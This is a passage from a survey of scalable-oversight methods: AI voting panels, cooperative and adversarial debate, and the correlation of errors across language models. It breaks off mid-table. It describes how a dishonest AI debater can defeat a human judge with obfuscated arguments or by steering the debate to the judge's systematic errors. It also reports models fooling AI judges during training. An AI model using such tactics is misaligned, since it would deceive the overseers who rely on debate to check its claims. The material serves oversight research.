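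These results follow almost directly from the way the systems update. Each system in the model keeps a count for each answer and adds one whenever that answer is given, whatever reasons came with it. As in a plain vote, the two objections to the lemma would count only as two answers of "flawed", even if one contained a counterexample that the other five systems could verify in a minute. The theorem therefore shows that debate doesn't help on average when participants react only to how many peers hold each view. It doesn't cover debates in which participants can check an argument.

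If the model is changed so that correct answers come with better arguments and count double, the expected belief after one round rises from 80% to about 86%. If the wrong answers are more convincing and count double instead, it falls to about 73%. In a related result, Choi and colleagues make accuracy rise from round to round by fixing every correct answer in place once a system has given it, but this requires the answer key.

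Experiments are needed to tell whether real systems behave like the counting model. When Choi and colleagues tested small models, average accuracy stayed roughly flat over five rounds on most tasks, although one model's fell from 49% to 40% on formal logic. Flat averages fit the counting model, but they would also appear if systems weighed reasons and were talked out of correct answers about as often as into them.

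### Similar systems and shared misconceptions

Language models read whole responses, and a richer model of debate should let the content of a response matter. Estornell and Liu (2024), in *Multi-LLM Debate*, assume that a system first infers a "concept" behind the question, meaning roughly an idea of what is going on in it, and then answers according to that concept. The responses of its peers serve as further evidence about the concept. For each candidate concept θ, the system's weight is proportional to

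$$P(\theta)\,P(x\mid\theta)\prod_{j=1}^{n}P(z_j\mid\theta)$$

where x is the question and z₁ to zₙ are the responses it has read. The product treats the responses as separate pieces of evidence, even when one shared mistake produced them all.

Suppose one of the two dissenters starts with odds of 10 to 1 that the lemma is false. It then reads five approvals, each three times as likely if the lemma is true, and one further objection, three times as likely if the lemma is false. The five approvals multiply the odds for the lemma by 243 and the objection divides them by 3, so the dissenter ends up with odds of about 8 to 1 that the lemma is true. If it had recognized that the five approvals repeat a single mistake and counted them as one, its odds would have stayed at 10 to 1 that the lemma is false.

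Estornell and Liu prove several results of this kind. If the panel consists of copies of one model, the probability that a round changes the most likely concept approaches zero as the panel grows. If many responses point to the same concept, they eventually outweigh both the other responses and the question. If some members share a misconception, meaning they usually judge that a wrong concept explains the question better than the right one, the debate's expected accuracy falls as their number rises.

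The first two are limit theorems, and a panel of seven may be far from the limit. A strong reason can also outweigh a majority in this model. If the other objection had contained a counterexample that was a thousand times as likely to turn up if the lemma were false as if it were true, the dissenter would have become more confident that the lemma was false, at odds of about 41 to 1, despite the five approvals. This requires the systems to recognize that the counterexample is valid.

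As one remedy, Estornell and Liu propose removing near-duplicate responses before each round and passing on only the most varied ones. They prove that this makes a panel less likely to settle on a misconception that at least half of its members share. The mathematician could do this by hand by showing the seven systems one of the five approvals and both objections.

### What an adversarial debate can settle in principle

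In adversarial debate, an outside judge has to check the debaters' reasons. Irving and colleagues analyzed how much debate could expand the range of questions a judge can decide. They replaced the human judge with a fast algorithm, H, and asked which questions could then be answered through debate.

Without any help, the judge can answer only questions that H solves directly. In complexity theory these form the class P, the problems that a computer can solve in a number of steps that grows as a polynomial in the length of the question. If one system may supply a statement x for the judge to check, the judge can also handle problems whose solutions are hard to find but easy to verify, a class called NP. With an opponent who may reply y, the answer is yes if

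$$\exists x\,\forall y\;\,H(q,x,y)=1$$

In words, there is some opening statement x about the question q that survives every possible reply y. Each further round adds another "there is" or "for every". If the number of rounds can grow polynomially with the length of the question, the game can answer every question in PSPACE, the class of problems a computer can solve with a polynomial amount of memory, even if it needs exponentially many steps.

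PSPACE includes problems far too large for the judge to work through. Irving and colleagues give the example of counting the primes below some enormous number. One debater states the total and the count for each half of the range, and the judge checks that the two counts add up to the total. If the total is wrong, at least one of the counts must be wrong too, and the opponent says which. They keep splitting the disputed part in this way until a single number is left, and the judge tests whether it is prime. The judge does only the additions and this one test, although the full count might take longer than anyone could wait.

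Games are the most natural case. A novice can't tell whether a champion's move in Go is the best one, but can count the score after two champions finish the game from there. However, *(When) Is Truth-telling Favored in AI Debate?* (2019) acknowledges that few problems are two-player games by default.

The theorem assumes a precisely stated question, optimal play, and a judge who never errs on the final check. It shows that every problem in PSPACE has a suitable judging algorithm, but not that a human judge resembles that algorithm or that training produces debaters who play close to optimally. Irving and colleagues call the results analogies and do not expect practical machine learning to solve all of PSPACE. They conclude from the theorem that debate can, in principle, solve problems that the judge could not solve alone.

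### Narrowing a proof to one line

The same halving works on a proof. Suppose the twenty pages expand into 1,024 small steps, each of which the mathematician could check if someone pointed it out. One system defends the proof and another attacks it.

The defender begins by stating everything the proof has established by line 512 that later lines use. The attacker must then say which half contains the error. For example, it might accept the defender's statement and dispute lines 513 to 1,024. The defender then states what holds at line 768, and the attacker chooses lines 513 to 768. The next two choices narrow the range to lines 641 to 768 and then to lines 641 to 704. After ten choices, only line 700 is left.

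At that point the defender has committed itself to ab = ac and a ≥ 0. From this it concludes, at line 700, that b = c. The attacker replies that a could be 0, in which case b = 2 and c = 3 satisfy the equation. The mathematician sees that 0 × 2 = 0 × 3 and rules that line 700 does not follow, without needing to understand the rest of the proof.

If the proof had been sound, a defender that reported each intermediate result truthfully could not have lost, because every path would have ended at a valid line. If the proof is flawed, at least one half must contain a bad step whatever the defender claims about the midpoint, and the attacker wins if it can identify that half. The defender must also state every fact that later lines use. If it left out that a might be 0, the judge could not tell whether line 700 follows.

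The ten choices explain why a debate can be short even when the argument is long. Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues (2026), in *Debate is efficient with your time*, asked how little of the transcript the judge has to read. They define the Debate Query Complexity of a yes-or-no question as the smallest number of bits, from the input and the transcript together, that a judge must inspect in order to decide correctly whenever the honest debater plays well. Their main theorem is

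$$\mathsf{PSPACE/poly}=\{f:\mathrm{DQC}(f)\le O(\log n)\}$$

where n is the length of the input. The suffix "/poly" means that for each input length the judge may also use a fixed reference table of moderate size. Essentially everything that a debate can efficiently decide, it can decide with a number of queries that grows only as the logarithm of the input length.

The proof uses a technique called cross-examination. One debater writes out the whole computation that the judge would otherwise have to perform, and the other points to one step that does not follow from its two inputs. If the computation has m steps, the judge reads log₂ m bits to learn which step is disputed, then three more for the step's result and its two inputs. For a computation of a million steps, the judge reads about 23 bits.

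Brown-Cohen and colleagues mention around 20 queries for an input of a million bits, however complex the problem is. That is close to the minimum for any question that depends on all of its input. The upper bound depends on the size of the judge's computation, but a check of a trillion steps would still take only about 43 queries.

However, a query in the theorem is one bit, while a single line of a research proof may take an expert an afternoon to check. The theorem also assumes debaters with unlimited computing power. Brown-Cohen and colleagues list as open problems whether the result holds without that assumption and whether debates between actual language models behave this way. The result is still encouraging for the mathematician because the length of a proof need not be an obstacle in itself, although she has to rely on the opponent to point to the right line.

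### Errors that nobody can locate

Irving and colleagues' debate game requires refuting a lie to be easier than lying, which is true only if a refutation exists and the opponent can find it. The PSPACE theorem guarantees that a refutation exists, and it assumes optimal play, which means the opponent always finds it. Real debaters have to search for a refutation and may not find one.

*Debate update*, by Barnes and Christiano, reports experiments in which people debated before human judges. Barnes and Christiano fixed several weaknesses in the rules but found one they could not fix. A dishonest debater can often construct an argument with a fatal error that is very hard to find. They call this an obfuscated argument.

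For example, suppose a debater claims that a certain 600-digit number is prime because it has no factor below its square root. A standard test quickly shows that the number is not prime but does not reveal a factor. The debater then splits the claim in two, saying that the lower half of the range contains no factor and that the upper half contains none. The opponent knows that at least one of these claims is false. To find out which, it would have to factor the number, and no known method for ordinary computers can do that at this size if the factors are large. If the debater kept halving the range, the opponent would have to choose the correct half about a thousand times in a row to reach a factor.

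In this case the opponent could win by presenting the test itself, if the rules allow a new line of argument. Often the opponent has no such test. An expert system may have good reason to think a proof is wrong, because the conclusion contradicts a great deal of other evidence, without knowing where the error is. If it has to guess, it has about a 0.1% chance of reaching the one bad line among the 1,024. The judge can't rule against every long argument in which nobody can find an error, because a correct one looks the same to her.

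The objection is serious because it applies even when the dishonest debater is no cleverer than the honest one. It is possible that neither debater knows where the error is. More capable systems will probably find errors that today's systems miss, but they can also write longer and subtler arguments, so greater ability on both sides does not obviously help.

In *Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate*, Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras (2023) drop the assumption that debaters have unlimited computing power and look for rules under which both the judge and the honest debater need only a manageable amount of computation. In the resulting game, the side arguing for the correct answer gets the larger expected payoff even when restricted to efficient strategies. One debater again writes out its steps in full, so an opponent with similar computing power can repeat them and point to the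 first one that is wrong.

This reply assumes that the honest side can write out its argument in steps a human can judge. *Debate, Oracles, and Obfuscated Arguments* explains why it may not be able to. A computation that is short in terms an AI can judge may become infeasibly long when broken into steps a human can judge. In the running example, a system may be right that the lemma holds but unable to spell out its reasons at a length anyone could produce. Debaters then have to break the problem down recursively and explore only part of the breakdown, which makes obfuscated arguments possible again.

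The newer reply, prover–estimator debate, drops the requirement to find the error. In *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras, 2025), one system, the prover, divides its claim into smaller claims, and the other, the estimator, assigns each a probability. The prover then has to pick a claim whose probability it thinks is wrong and say whether the correct figure is higher or lower, and the debate continues on that claim. If the prover has hidden an error so well that even it can't locate it, it has no reliable way to pick a bad estimate. The estimator does well by being honest about its uncertainty.

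Suppose an argument depends on a hundred independent claims and the estimator gives each a probability of 99%. The probability that all of them hold is only about 37%, so the argument fails to establish its conclusion even though each claim looks fine. But an honest prover whose hundred claims are all true may face the same estimates. The correct argument then fails too, and the error is hard to demonstrate because each estimate is off by only one percentage point.

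For this reason, the guarantee needs a stability assumption, roughly that small errors in the estimates for the parts don't greatly change the estimate for the whole. Arguments that rest on several independent lines of evidence are more likely to satisfy it. A long proof that needs every step looks like a bad fit, unless the estimates can be made extremely precise. The protocol may therefore suit a medical or historical question better than the mathematician's proof.

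All these results on debate, cooperative and adversarial, also assume that the systems do not coordinate with one another.

### Judges who err in predictable places

Even if the debaters find the decisive line of argument, the judge still has to rule on it correctly. In *Dodging systematic human errors in scalable oversight*, Hilton and Irving treat the human judge as an oracle that the procedure consults at the end of each line of argument. Asking the judge the same question repeatedly removes random variation in the answers, but does not help if the judge is consistently wrong about some kind of question.

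An adversarial debate can make such errors much more damaging, because the debaters influence which question the judge decides. Suppose the mathematician misjudges 1% of proof steps. In a proof with 1,024 valid steps, about ten will look wrong to her. A dishonest attacker who knows her weaknesses can steer the debate to one of these ten and win, although the proof is sound. A judge who is right about 99% of steps may therefore decide almost every debate of this kind wrongly.

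Voudouris, Witte and Akata (2026) make this objection in *Judge hacking in recursive debate protocols*. According to Carro and colleagues, the paper shows that systematic judge errors could let dishonest debaters win, and argues on theoretical grounds that juries of diverse judges could reduce the risk. An opposing debater also offers some protection, since it can warn the judge when the other side exploits such an error. Brown-Cohen and Kenton report in *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* that adding an opposing debater during training reduced how often a model fooled its AI judge. But a warning only works if the judge understands it, and the same systematic error may prevent that.

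The argument for juries is Condorcet's, applied to a single step of a proof. If seven jurors each misjudge 1% of the steps, and their errors are independent, a majority is wrong about any given step roughly once in three million cases. The chance that the attacker could win on at least one of the 1,024 steps is then about 1 in 2,900. With a single judge, there is almost always such a step.

If all seven jurors misjudge the same ten steps, the attacker wins as easily as before. Choosing people or models with different training is only an indirect way to prevent this. Some steps mislead nearly everyone, and a dishonest debater would look for them. In Carro and colleagues' experiments, voting made human judges more accurate but did not significantly improve the accuracy of AI models. A jury for the disputed lemma should probably include at least one person who learned the subject in a different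 tradition, and the mathematician could test the jurors beforehand on old proofs with known errors.

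## Records of many models' answers: how often they are wrong together

Testing jurors on old questions with known answers also shows whether AI systems share errors. Researchers put the same questions to many models, mark the answers against a key, and count how often two models miss the same question. Some overlap is inevitable, since two independent models that each get one question in five wrong will both be wrong on about one in twenty-five. For voting, the important measure is how far the actual overlap exceeds that rate.

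### Measuring shared errors

Suppose two systems answer 1,000 questions with four options each, and each gets 200 wrong. They miss 100 of the same questions, where independent systems would share about 40. On 60 of those 100 they choose the same wrong option. Researchers describe such a pair with several different numbers:

| Measure | Calculation | Value for this pair |
|---|---|---|
| Matching wrong answers | 60 of the 100 questions that both miss | 60% (33% by chance) |
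| Error correlation φ | (0.10 − 0.2 × 0.2) / (0.2 × 0.8) | 0.375 |
| Latent correlation ρ | the ρ at which the one-factor model produces 100 shared errors | about 0.6 |
| CAPA | (0.76 − 0.653) / (1 − 0.653) | 0.31 |
| Effective number of votes, for seven such systems | 7 / (1 + 6 × 0.375) | 2.2 |

The error correlation is the vote correlation from the mathematics of voting. If the systems have error rates e₁ and e₂ and both miss a share b of the questions, it is

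$$\phi=\frac{b-e_1e_2}{\sqrt{e_1(1-e_1)\,e_2(1-e_2)}}$$

A measure of how often systems are wrong together ignores which wrong answer they choose. That makes no difference on a yes/no question, but with four options, two wrong votes are more likely to outvote the right answer if they go to the same option. The rate of matching wrong answers ignores how often the systems are wrong together, so two systems that share only one error and give the same wrong answer would score 100%.

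*Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (Goel, Strüber and colleagues, 2025) proposes CAPA (chance adjusted probabilistic agreement) to cover both. The pair above gives the same answer to 76% of the questions (700 that both get right and 60 with the same wrong option). Two independent systems of the same accuracy, with errors spread evenly over the wrong options, would agree on 65.3%. CAPA is the amount by which actual agreement exceeds this chance level, divided by the largest excess possible. The full version uses the probability that each model gives to every option instead of just its final choice.

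Differences in difficulty between questions also raise all these figures, and swapping one model on a panel for another doesn't make a hard question easier.

### Repeated runs and different models

Li and Hai had 28 models judge 1,557 items four times each, for a total of 174,384 votes. Their measurements suggested the latent correlation of 0.6 used in the worked examples. Twenty of the models were open models with 0.5 to 35 billion parameters, which is small by current standards. The other eight, including Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5, ran on their providers' servers. Many of the bad items contained a deliberate fault, such as one altered number in a school-mathematics solution or a small change that made a program fail its tests.

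When the same model judged an item several times, the median latent correlation between its runs was 1.00 and the mean was 0.84. A vote among three such runs lowered the average loss by only 0.001. Between open models from different families, the correlation averaged 0.58 on good items and 0.60 on bad ones, with the middle 90% of values between 0.24 and 0.85. So if the mathematician can get seven opinions, she should get each from a different system instead of asking the same one repeatedly.

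Fitting the threshold to costs and correlations cut the loss by 15.7% overall, by 19.9% on panels that contained different models, and by only 2.0% on repeated runs of one model. The number of votes a rule requires hardly matters when the votes are nearly identical.

Larger panels helped only modestly. Going from 3 to 25 models reduced the loss on factual claims from 0.245 to 0.194, with similar gains on programs and trick questions. On the mathematical solutions, the loss rose slightly, from 0.895 to 0.921. Many of the small models could barely tell correct solutions from faulty ones, and including them added mostly noise.

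When Li and Hai repeated these one-word votes but let the models reason step by step, the latent correlation on bad items among eleven open models fell by 0.13 to 0.36, depending on the task, though the fall in mathematics could be chance. Among the eight models on providers' servers, it went from 0.78 to 0.76 on trick questions and from 0.90 to 0.84 on factual claims, and neither change is distinguishable from zero. The figures for factual claims rest on only three pairs of models without reasoning and one pair with it, because the method can't estimate a correlation for models that are almost always right or almost always give the same verdict. It is therefore still unclear whether reasoning makes the strongest models err more independently.

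### Panels against their best member

Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, gave nine models from seven families 1,000 pairs of sentences and asked whether the second sentence follows from the first, contradicts it, or does neither. The most common answer among 100 human annotators counted as correct. The models' errors had an average correlation of 0.39, which makes nine votes worth about 2.2 independent ones. All nine models were wrong on 51 of the pairs, whereas fewer than one such pair would be expected if their errors were independent.

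Kohli repeated the test on other sentence pairs (SNLI), on a choice between two explanations (AlphaNLI), and on a choice between two answers to a user's request (RewardBench). Manrique, Gutiérrez and colleagues (2026), in *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?*, put 305 multiple-choice questions to fifteen models. The results all point the same way:

| Test | Majority of the panel | Best member | Independent voting would give |
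|---|---|---|---|
| Sentence pairs (MNLI), 9 models | 72.0% | 71.8% | 94.0% |
| Sentence pairs (SNLI), 9 models | 77.7% | 84.2% | 91.7% |
| Explanations (AlphaNLI), 9 models | 88.7% | 91.2% | 96.3% |
| Preferred answers (RewardBench), 9 models | 92.7% | 95.5% | 99.5% |
| Colombian law, 15 models | 84.3% | 90.5% | about 98% |

The last figure for Colombian law follows from the models' average accuracy of 74.6% and does not appear in the paper. Unlike Kohli's predictions for the sentence tests, it does not account for differences in difficulty.

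Again, only someone with the answer key could have picked the best member. In the Colombian test, the vote beat the average model by almost ten points, so it was a better choice than a model picked at random. But four of the fifteen models did better than the vote. A user who picked one of those four, perhaps from its record on other legal questions, would have gained nothing by consulting the rest.

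Manrique and colleagues also report that at least one model was right on 98.4% of the questions, and conclude that the panel as a whole knows the answer but that no unsupervised rule can recover it. However, fifteen random guesses among four options would include at least one correct answer 98.7% of the time, so the 98.4% figure is little evidence that the panel knows the answer.

Kohli tried two ways of weighting the votes. One estimates how each model tends to err from the votes alone, and the other weights models by their accuracy, which requires part of the answer key. Neither closed more than 11% of the gap between the majority and independent voting on any of the four tests. On the first set of sentence pairs, removing a single model improved the panel's accuracy in six of nine cases. The largest gain, 1.3 points, came from removing Gemini 2.5 Pro, whose errors overlapped heavily with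 those of Claude Sonnet 4.5.

Answers were still more reliable when all nine models agreed (90.9% correct) than when at least one dissented (63.1%). A user can therefore treat dissent as a warning, but unanimous answers were wrong 9.1% of the time. If the models' errors had been independent, that rate would have been about 0.02%.

Some of the sentence pairs in these tests are ambiguous, so a model that deviates from the human majority may have chosen another reasonable reading. But even on the 179 pairs where at least 80% of the annotators agreed, Kohli found that the nine models were worth only 2.7 independent votes. Differences in difficulty explained 6.8% of the panel's shortfall against independent voting on the first set, or 13.5% with a finer division by difficulty. However, Kohli measured difficulty by how much people disagreed, so this correction misses questions that are easy for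 people but hard for language models.

Kohli also estimates that ten human annotators are worth 4.0 to 5.8 independent votes on the same items, about twice as many as the nine models. The comparison favors the annotators because the answer key is their own majority opinion, so an error that most of them share counts as the right answer.

### Whether better models share more errors

In *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025) analyzed two public collections of models' answers to multiple-choice questions. In Stanford's Helm collection, with 71 models and 14,042 questions, when two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong option 60% of the time on average, compared with 33% by chance. In a Hugging Face collection, with 349 models and 12,032 questions, most of which had ten options, they did so 42% of the time, compared with 13% by chance.

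Kim and colleagues then estimated which properties of a pair of models are associated with matching errors. In the Helm collection, their estimates imply a matching-error rate of about 74% for two models that are each one standard deviation more accurate than average. Coming from the same company added only two percentage points. In the Hugging Face collection, accuracy mattered less, and a shared company or architecture each added about seven points.

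The questions that accurate models still miss may be those with an especially tempting wrong option or a mistake in the answer key, which could explain part of this trend. Goel and colleagues tested this on the answers of 130 models. They sorted the models into five groups by accuracy and compared each model with those from other developers in its group. CAPA rose clearly with accuracy but was only slightly higher on harder questions, so difficulty alone probably doesn't account for the trend. However, CAPA is calculated as if independent models spread their errors evenly over the wrong options, so tempting options may still explain some of it.

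Both analyses rely on models that are now old. *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (2026) repeats the comparison with newer ones. Frontier models were more accurate than small open ones as judges on RewardBench, but their remaining errors overlapped more. The average error correlation was 0.42 between judges from different providers, about the same as the 0.40 between different Gemini models. Li and Hai's figures of 0.78 and 0.90 for models on providers' servers, against 0.60 for open models across all tasks, fit the same pattern, though they come from few pairs.

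However, strong models from different companies can have quite different weaknesses. *Response drift across frontier large language models* (2026) scored how far frontier models deviated from the expected response on 62 tasks. Within one group of models, deviations correlated at 0.90 on average, and at 0.84 after adjusting for difficulty. But the correlation between a Claude and a Gemini model, the pair with the highest fidelity, was only 0.12. Kohli, though, found that the errors of another Claude and another Gemini model were the most strongly correlated of all 36 pairs, so a brand name is a poor guide to which models complement each other.

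The Colombian test doesn't add to the evidence for convergence. Manrique and colleagues found that the strongest models cluster across companies, with Claude Opus 4.5 closer to Gemini 3.1 Pro than to Claude Sonnet 4.5. But they grouped models by how often they give the same answer, right or wrong. Two models that are each right 90% of the time agree on at least 80% of the questions whatever their errors, so accurate models would cluster anyway.

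On balance, the errors of better models seem to be more strongly correlated, but a higher correlation does not mean more shared errors. Two systems that are each right 80% of the time, with an error correlation of 0.375, are both wrong on 10% of questions. If their successors are each right 95% of the time and the correlation rises to 0.6, both are wrong on only about 3%. The successors are clearly better, alone and as a panel, but the user learns less from consulting a second one, because it is less likely to catch the errors the first still makes.

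### Why the errors coincide

Most large models learn from overlapping text, developers often train one model on another's output (distillation), and they often use similar methods to shape their models' behavior after initial training. *Three Ceilings* (2026), an economic analysis of markets for expert advice, cites an audit that traces shared behavior across model families to these three sources. It also assumes, but does not show, that progress removes a model's individual errors faster than the errors it shares with other models. This is plausible and would explain the trend above.

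Some models are probably more closely related than users know. Kim and colleagues found that a Google model and one from the company Writer both missed about 22% of the questions on the test, and chose the same wrong option on 99.87% of those. The researchers knew of no public statement that the two models were related.

Tempting wrong answers can also lead models with no common ancestry to make the same mistakes. On the Colombian questions, the models that failed chose the same wrong option 87% of the time. *ADAGE* (2026), a test of analogies in Arabic, Amharic and Japanese, includes some wrong options that are near misses and others that are unrelated. In Arabic and Japanese, models were drawn to the near misses, especially the more capable models. In Amharic, which the models hardly understood, their errors were spread evenly across the wrong options. A model has to understand a question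 fairly well to be misled by a near miss. The disputed lemma may pose this problem, because it may resemble a true one closely enough to mislead only those who know the subject.

Two models may give the same wrong answer because that answer attracts models in general or because the two models are related. To separate these causes, *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models* (2026) uses all the other models' answers to estimate how attractive each wrong option is, then tests whether a given pair shares wrong answers more often than this would predict. The test set was GPQA-Diamond, a collection of graduate-level science questions. Among comparisons in which at least one model was wrong, both gave the same wrong answer 46.5% of the time in one of four example pairs and 2.1% in another. For someone choosing a panel, testing specific pairs is more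 useful than averaging over all pairs.

Faulty answer keys also create apparent shared errors, because several models that answer correctly will all be marked wrong. In the Colombian test, the hardest questions included one with an option that read "thirty percent (10%)", two that depended on a document the models never received, and one about a ruling too recent for their training data. Such items seem to explain only a small part of the correlation. In *Shared Item-Level Error Limits the Aggregation of Small Language Models* (2026), which examined back-of-the-envelope numerical estimates, an audit flagged 5.5% of the reference answers as possibly wrong, but removing them changed the average shared error per question by only 5.3%.

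If shared training and tempting errors are the main causes, using models from several companies can give only limited help. In Kohli's panel, error correlations were about 0.44 between models from the same family and 0.39 between models from different families. Keeping only the best model from each of the seven families left 1.9 effective votes, slightly fewer than the 2.1 expected from seven average members. After allowing for ability and task, Li and Hai found no clear difference either. *Agreement Overstates Evidence* reports that mixing strong and weak models adds independent evidence. But the Colombian vote did worse than its best member partly because weak models' votes counted equally, so a mixed panel probably needs unequal weights.

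Shared errors also affect AI judges that might be used to settle a disagreement. Goel and colleagues had nine models mark other models' written answers without an answer key. All nine gave higher marks to models whose mistakes resembled their own, even after the researchers corrected for accuracy. One large Qwen model marked 71% of a small Qwen model's answers correct and 67% of a Llama model's, although the Llama model did better on the multiple-choice version of the questions (51% against 41%). If the mathematician asks an eighth system to rule on the lemma, it may side with the five because it shares an error with them.

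### From answer keys to open questions

Nearly all of this evidence comes from multiple-choice questions, and that format can itself distort the results. *Where Cross-Question Structure in LLM Errors Comes From* (Ali, 2026) examined errors across 24 models and found that the largest pattern, apart from overall skill, was a preference for particular answer letters. The preference stayed with the letters when the options were reordered. But the pattern depended on one very small model, so it is unlikely to explain the correlations between strong models.

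Models' errors also coincide on numerical estimates, where there are no options to choose from. *Shared Item-Level Error Limits the Aggregation of Small Language Models* gives a correlation of 0.91 between single estimates from the same model and 0.59 between estimates from different models. Fortuna and Bertalanič calculated that about 87% of the squared error on such questions comes from a bias that all runs of a model share, so averaging many runs reduced the error by only about 6%. They also found that a team of five small models from different families outperformed each of its members, which rarely happened when teams voted on questions with a single right answer. These were all small models, though, and long written arguments remain largely unexamined. In the Colombian test, the best score for the factual correctness of written answers was 0.45 out of 1, so multiple-choice results may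 be a poor guide to the errors in a full legal opinion.

Of these records, forecasts are the most similar to questions that nobody can yet answer. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) compared predictions by GPT-4o, a Claude model and a Gemini model on 568 questions and found an average correlation of 0.77 between their errors. It cites a typical range of 0.1 to 0.3 for human forecasters. Removing questions whose outcomes the models might have seen in training left the result unchanged. But when something unlikely happens, every sensible forecaster errs in the same direction, so part of this correlation would appear even if the models had nothing in common.

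On an unsolved mathematical problem, the dependence could be weaker, because the systems will not have memorized the same wrong answer from the internet and their guesses may scatter, or stronger, because they have read the same papers and may share the assumption that has kept everyone from the solution. A planted arithmetic slip also differs from a gap that the author of a twenty-page proof missed. To test something closer to her own case, the mathematician could collect recent proofs in her field whose flaws specialists found only after the systems' training had ended, and count how many of the seven systems miss each flaw.

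## Benchmark experiments: voting against cooperative debate

A vote cannot correct an error that most of the panel shares, but cooperative debate might, because a system that reads a sound objection can change its answer before the vote. Researchers have compared the two procedures on many benchmarks, mostly with small models. Voting usually did as well as debate or better, and it used much less compute.

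### What a fair comparison needs

A fair test gives debate and a plain vote the same models, the same questions and the same computing budget. Even then, debate can score higher without any benefit from the exchange itself, because each model processes the question again and may correct its own mistake.

To rule this out, an experiment also needs a control in which every copy revises its own answer without seeing the others', and the panel then votes as usual. If revising alone helps as much as debate, the exchange added nothing.

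Du and colleagues published the first positive results in 2023, before most of these controls were common. *Statistical Scouting Finds Debate-Safe but Not Debate-Useful Cases* (Hu, Shen and Lakshmipathi, 2026) notes that the early debate studies did not hold the computing budget equal. According to *If Multi-Agent Debate is the Answer, What is the Question?* (Zhang, Cui and colleagues, 2025), Du and colleagues also did not compare debate with chain-of-thought prompting, in which the user asks one model to reason step by step.

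Zhang and colleagues made that comparison for five debate methods, using four models and nine benchmarks. Du and colleagues' method beat a single step-by-step answer in 5 of the 36 combinations of model and benchmark, tied in 16 and lost in 15. None of the other four methods won more often. Du and colleagues' prompts explain part of the deficit, because they do not explicitly ask the debaters to reason step by step. Adding that instruction consistently improved the method's results.

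### Voting on the opening answers

Choi and colleagues asked how much of the benefit of debate remains if the panel votes immediately. They ran panels of five copies on seven benchmarks, which covered arithmetic, school mathematics, medicine, formal logic, two kinds of common-sense question and the choice of the better of two replies. The averages were:

| | Qwen2.5-7B | Llama-3.1-8B |
|---|---|---|
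| One copy alone | 72.1% | 62.0% |
| Best debate variant | 73.8% | 69.9% |
| Majority vote on the opening answers | 76.9% | 72.4% |

The comparison favors debate in two ways. The debate row shows the best of nine variants, chosen after the scores were known, and debate also used far more computing power than the vote. In two rounds of debate after the opening answers, five copies write a total of fifteen answers and read forty. By Sajjadi Mohammadabadi's formula, that takes as much computing power as 35 independent answers if the model writes half of the tokens in an independent answer, while the vote used five answers.

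However, the averages combine very different results across subjects. On arithmetic, one copy of Qwen2.5-7B was right 81% of the time and the vote was right 99% of the time, while debate was right 76% of the time after two rounds and 67% after five. The vote also won on school mathematics, by 94.0% to 88.7%. On the other five benchmarks combined, two-round debate was slightly ahead, by 70.3% to 69.1%. With Qwen, voting's overall advantage over debate therefore came entirely from mathematics. With Llama, the vote led on those five benchmarks as well, by 66.1% to 64.6%.

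Voting probably works well for arithmetic because wrong answers are spread over many numbers, so a few matching correct answers are enough to win. On a multiple-choice question, the wrong answers concentrate on a tempting option. The mathematician's question about her proof has only two possible answers, so every mistaken vote goes to the same one.

A larger model, Qwen2.5-32B, narrowed the gap. The vote scored 94.3% on school mathematics and the best debate 94.0%, and the two tied on the other benchmark that Choi and colleagues tried. Giving copies of the 7B model different roles, such as doctor or psychologist, put debate ahead on medical questions, by 84.2% to 82.4%. The roles did not help on school mathematics, where the vote still led by almost five points.

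### The same ceiling for every procedure

Hu and colleagues gave each procedure the same limit of 960 generated tokens per question. One model could use them for a single answer, for three answers and a vote, or for a debate between two copies in which a moderator gave the verdict. The questions came from GSM8K, a school mathematics test, and MuSiQue, which requires combining facts from several passages.

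| | Single answer | Vote of three | Debate |
|---|---|---|---|
| MuSiQue, Llama 3.1 8B | 39.7% | 40.3% | 43.7% |
| MuSiQue, Ministral 3 8B | 48.3% | 49.0% | 47.0% |
| School mathematics, Llama 3.1 8B | 81.3% | 83.3% | 60.7% |
| School mathematics, Ministral 3 8B | 90.7% | 74.7% | 79.3% |

Debate came first only once, and that result is hard to interpret because the two methods had the same token limit but used very different amounts of it. In the Llama debates on MuSiQue, the copies and the moderator wrote a median of 518 tokens, while the three voters together wrote 26. The extra writing may have helped more than having the copies oppose each other.

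The school mathematics results may partly reflect the experiment's settings. Each debater had at most 192 tokens for its opening statement, which is tight for a calculation with several steps and may explain some of Llama's collapse. Hu and colleagues suspect that Ministral's poor voting result came from a randomness setting that was too high for arithmetic. The table is therefore weak evidence against debate in general, but it shows that neither voting nor debate is a safe default for models of this size.

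### Panels that judge a solution

The mathematician wants someone else's reasoning checked, which is a different task from solving a problem. *SLMJURY* (Laddha, Pradhan and Srivastava, 2026) tested sixteen small models as judges of whether a given solution was correct. The best single judge, Phi-4, was right 89.55% of the time. The best of the ten possible three-judge panels drawn from the top five judges was right 89.61% of the time. The 0.06-point improvement is about half the standard error, and choosing the highest-scoring panel may have inflated it.

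Debate lowered accuracy in every configuration Laddha and colleagues tested. Three instances of Qwen3-4B criticized one another's verdicts for up to five rounds and reached 87.04% accuracy, compared with 87.81% for the same model alone. The best panel of different models reached 84.52%, 3.29 points below its strongest member. Laddha and colleagues suggest that a bare verdict of "correct" or "incorrect" gives the judges little to discuss, so a judge that had been right can adopt another's confident wrong verdict.

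Their judges also had the reference answer, so much of the job was comparing two answers, which leaves little to argue about. A panel examining a new proof has no reference answer, and an objection to a particular lemma contains more information than a verdict. These results therefore provide little evidence about whether discussion would help the mathematician's seven systems.

### Revising alone

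*The Cost of Consensus* (Bertalanič and Fortuna, 2026) provides the best test of the effect of exchanging answers. In each panel, ten copies of the same model gave an opening answer, revised it twice, and then voted. The conditions differed only in what each copy received before revising: its nine peers' answers in the debate, solutions to unrelated problems in the second condition, and only its own previous answer in the third.

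The experiments used GSM-Hard, a school mathematics test with awkwardly large numbers, and MMLU-Hard, a selection of difficult MMLU questions in subjects such as college physics and accounting. The table gives each panel's accuracy and, for comparison, the accuracy of a single answer from one copy.

| | Single answer | Debate | Unrelated solutions | Revising alone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GSM-Hard, Qwen2.5-7B | 25.6% | 58.8% | 63.2% | 61.0% |
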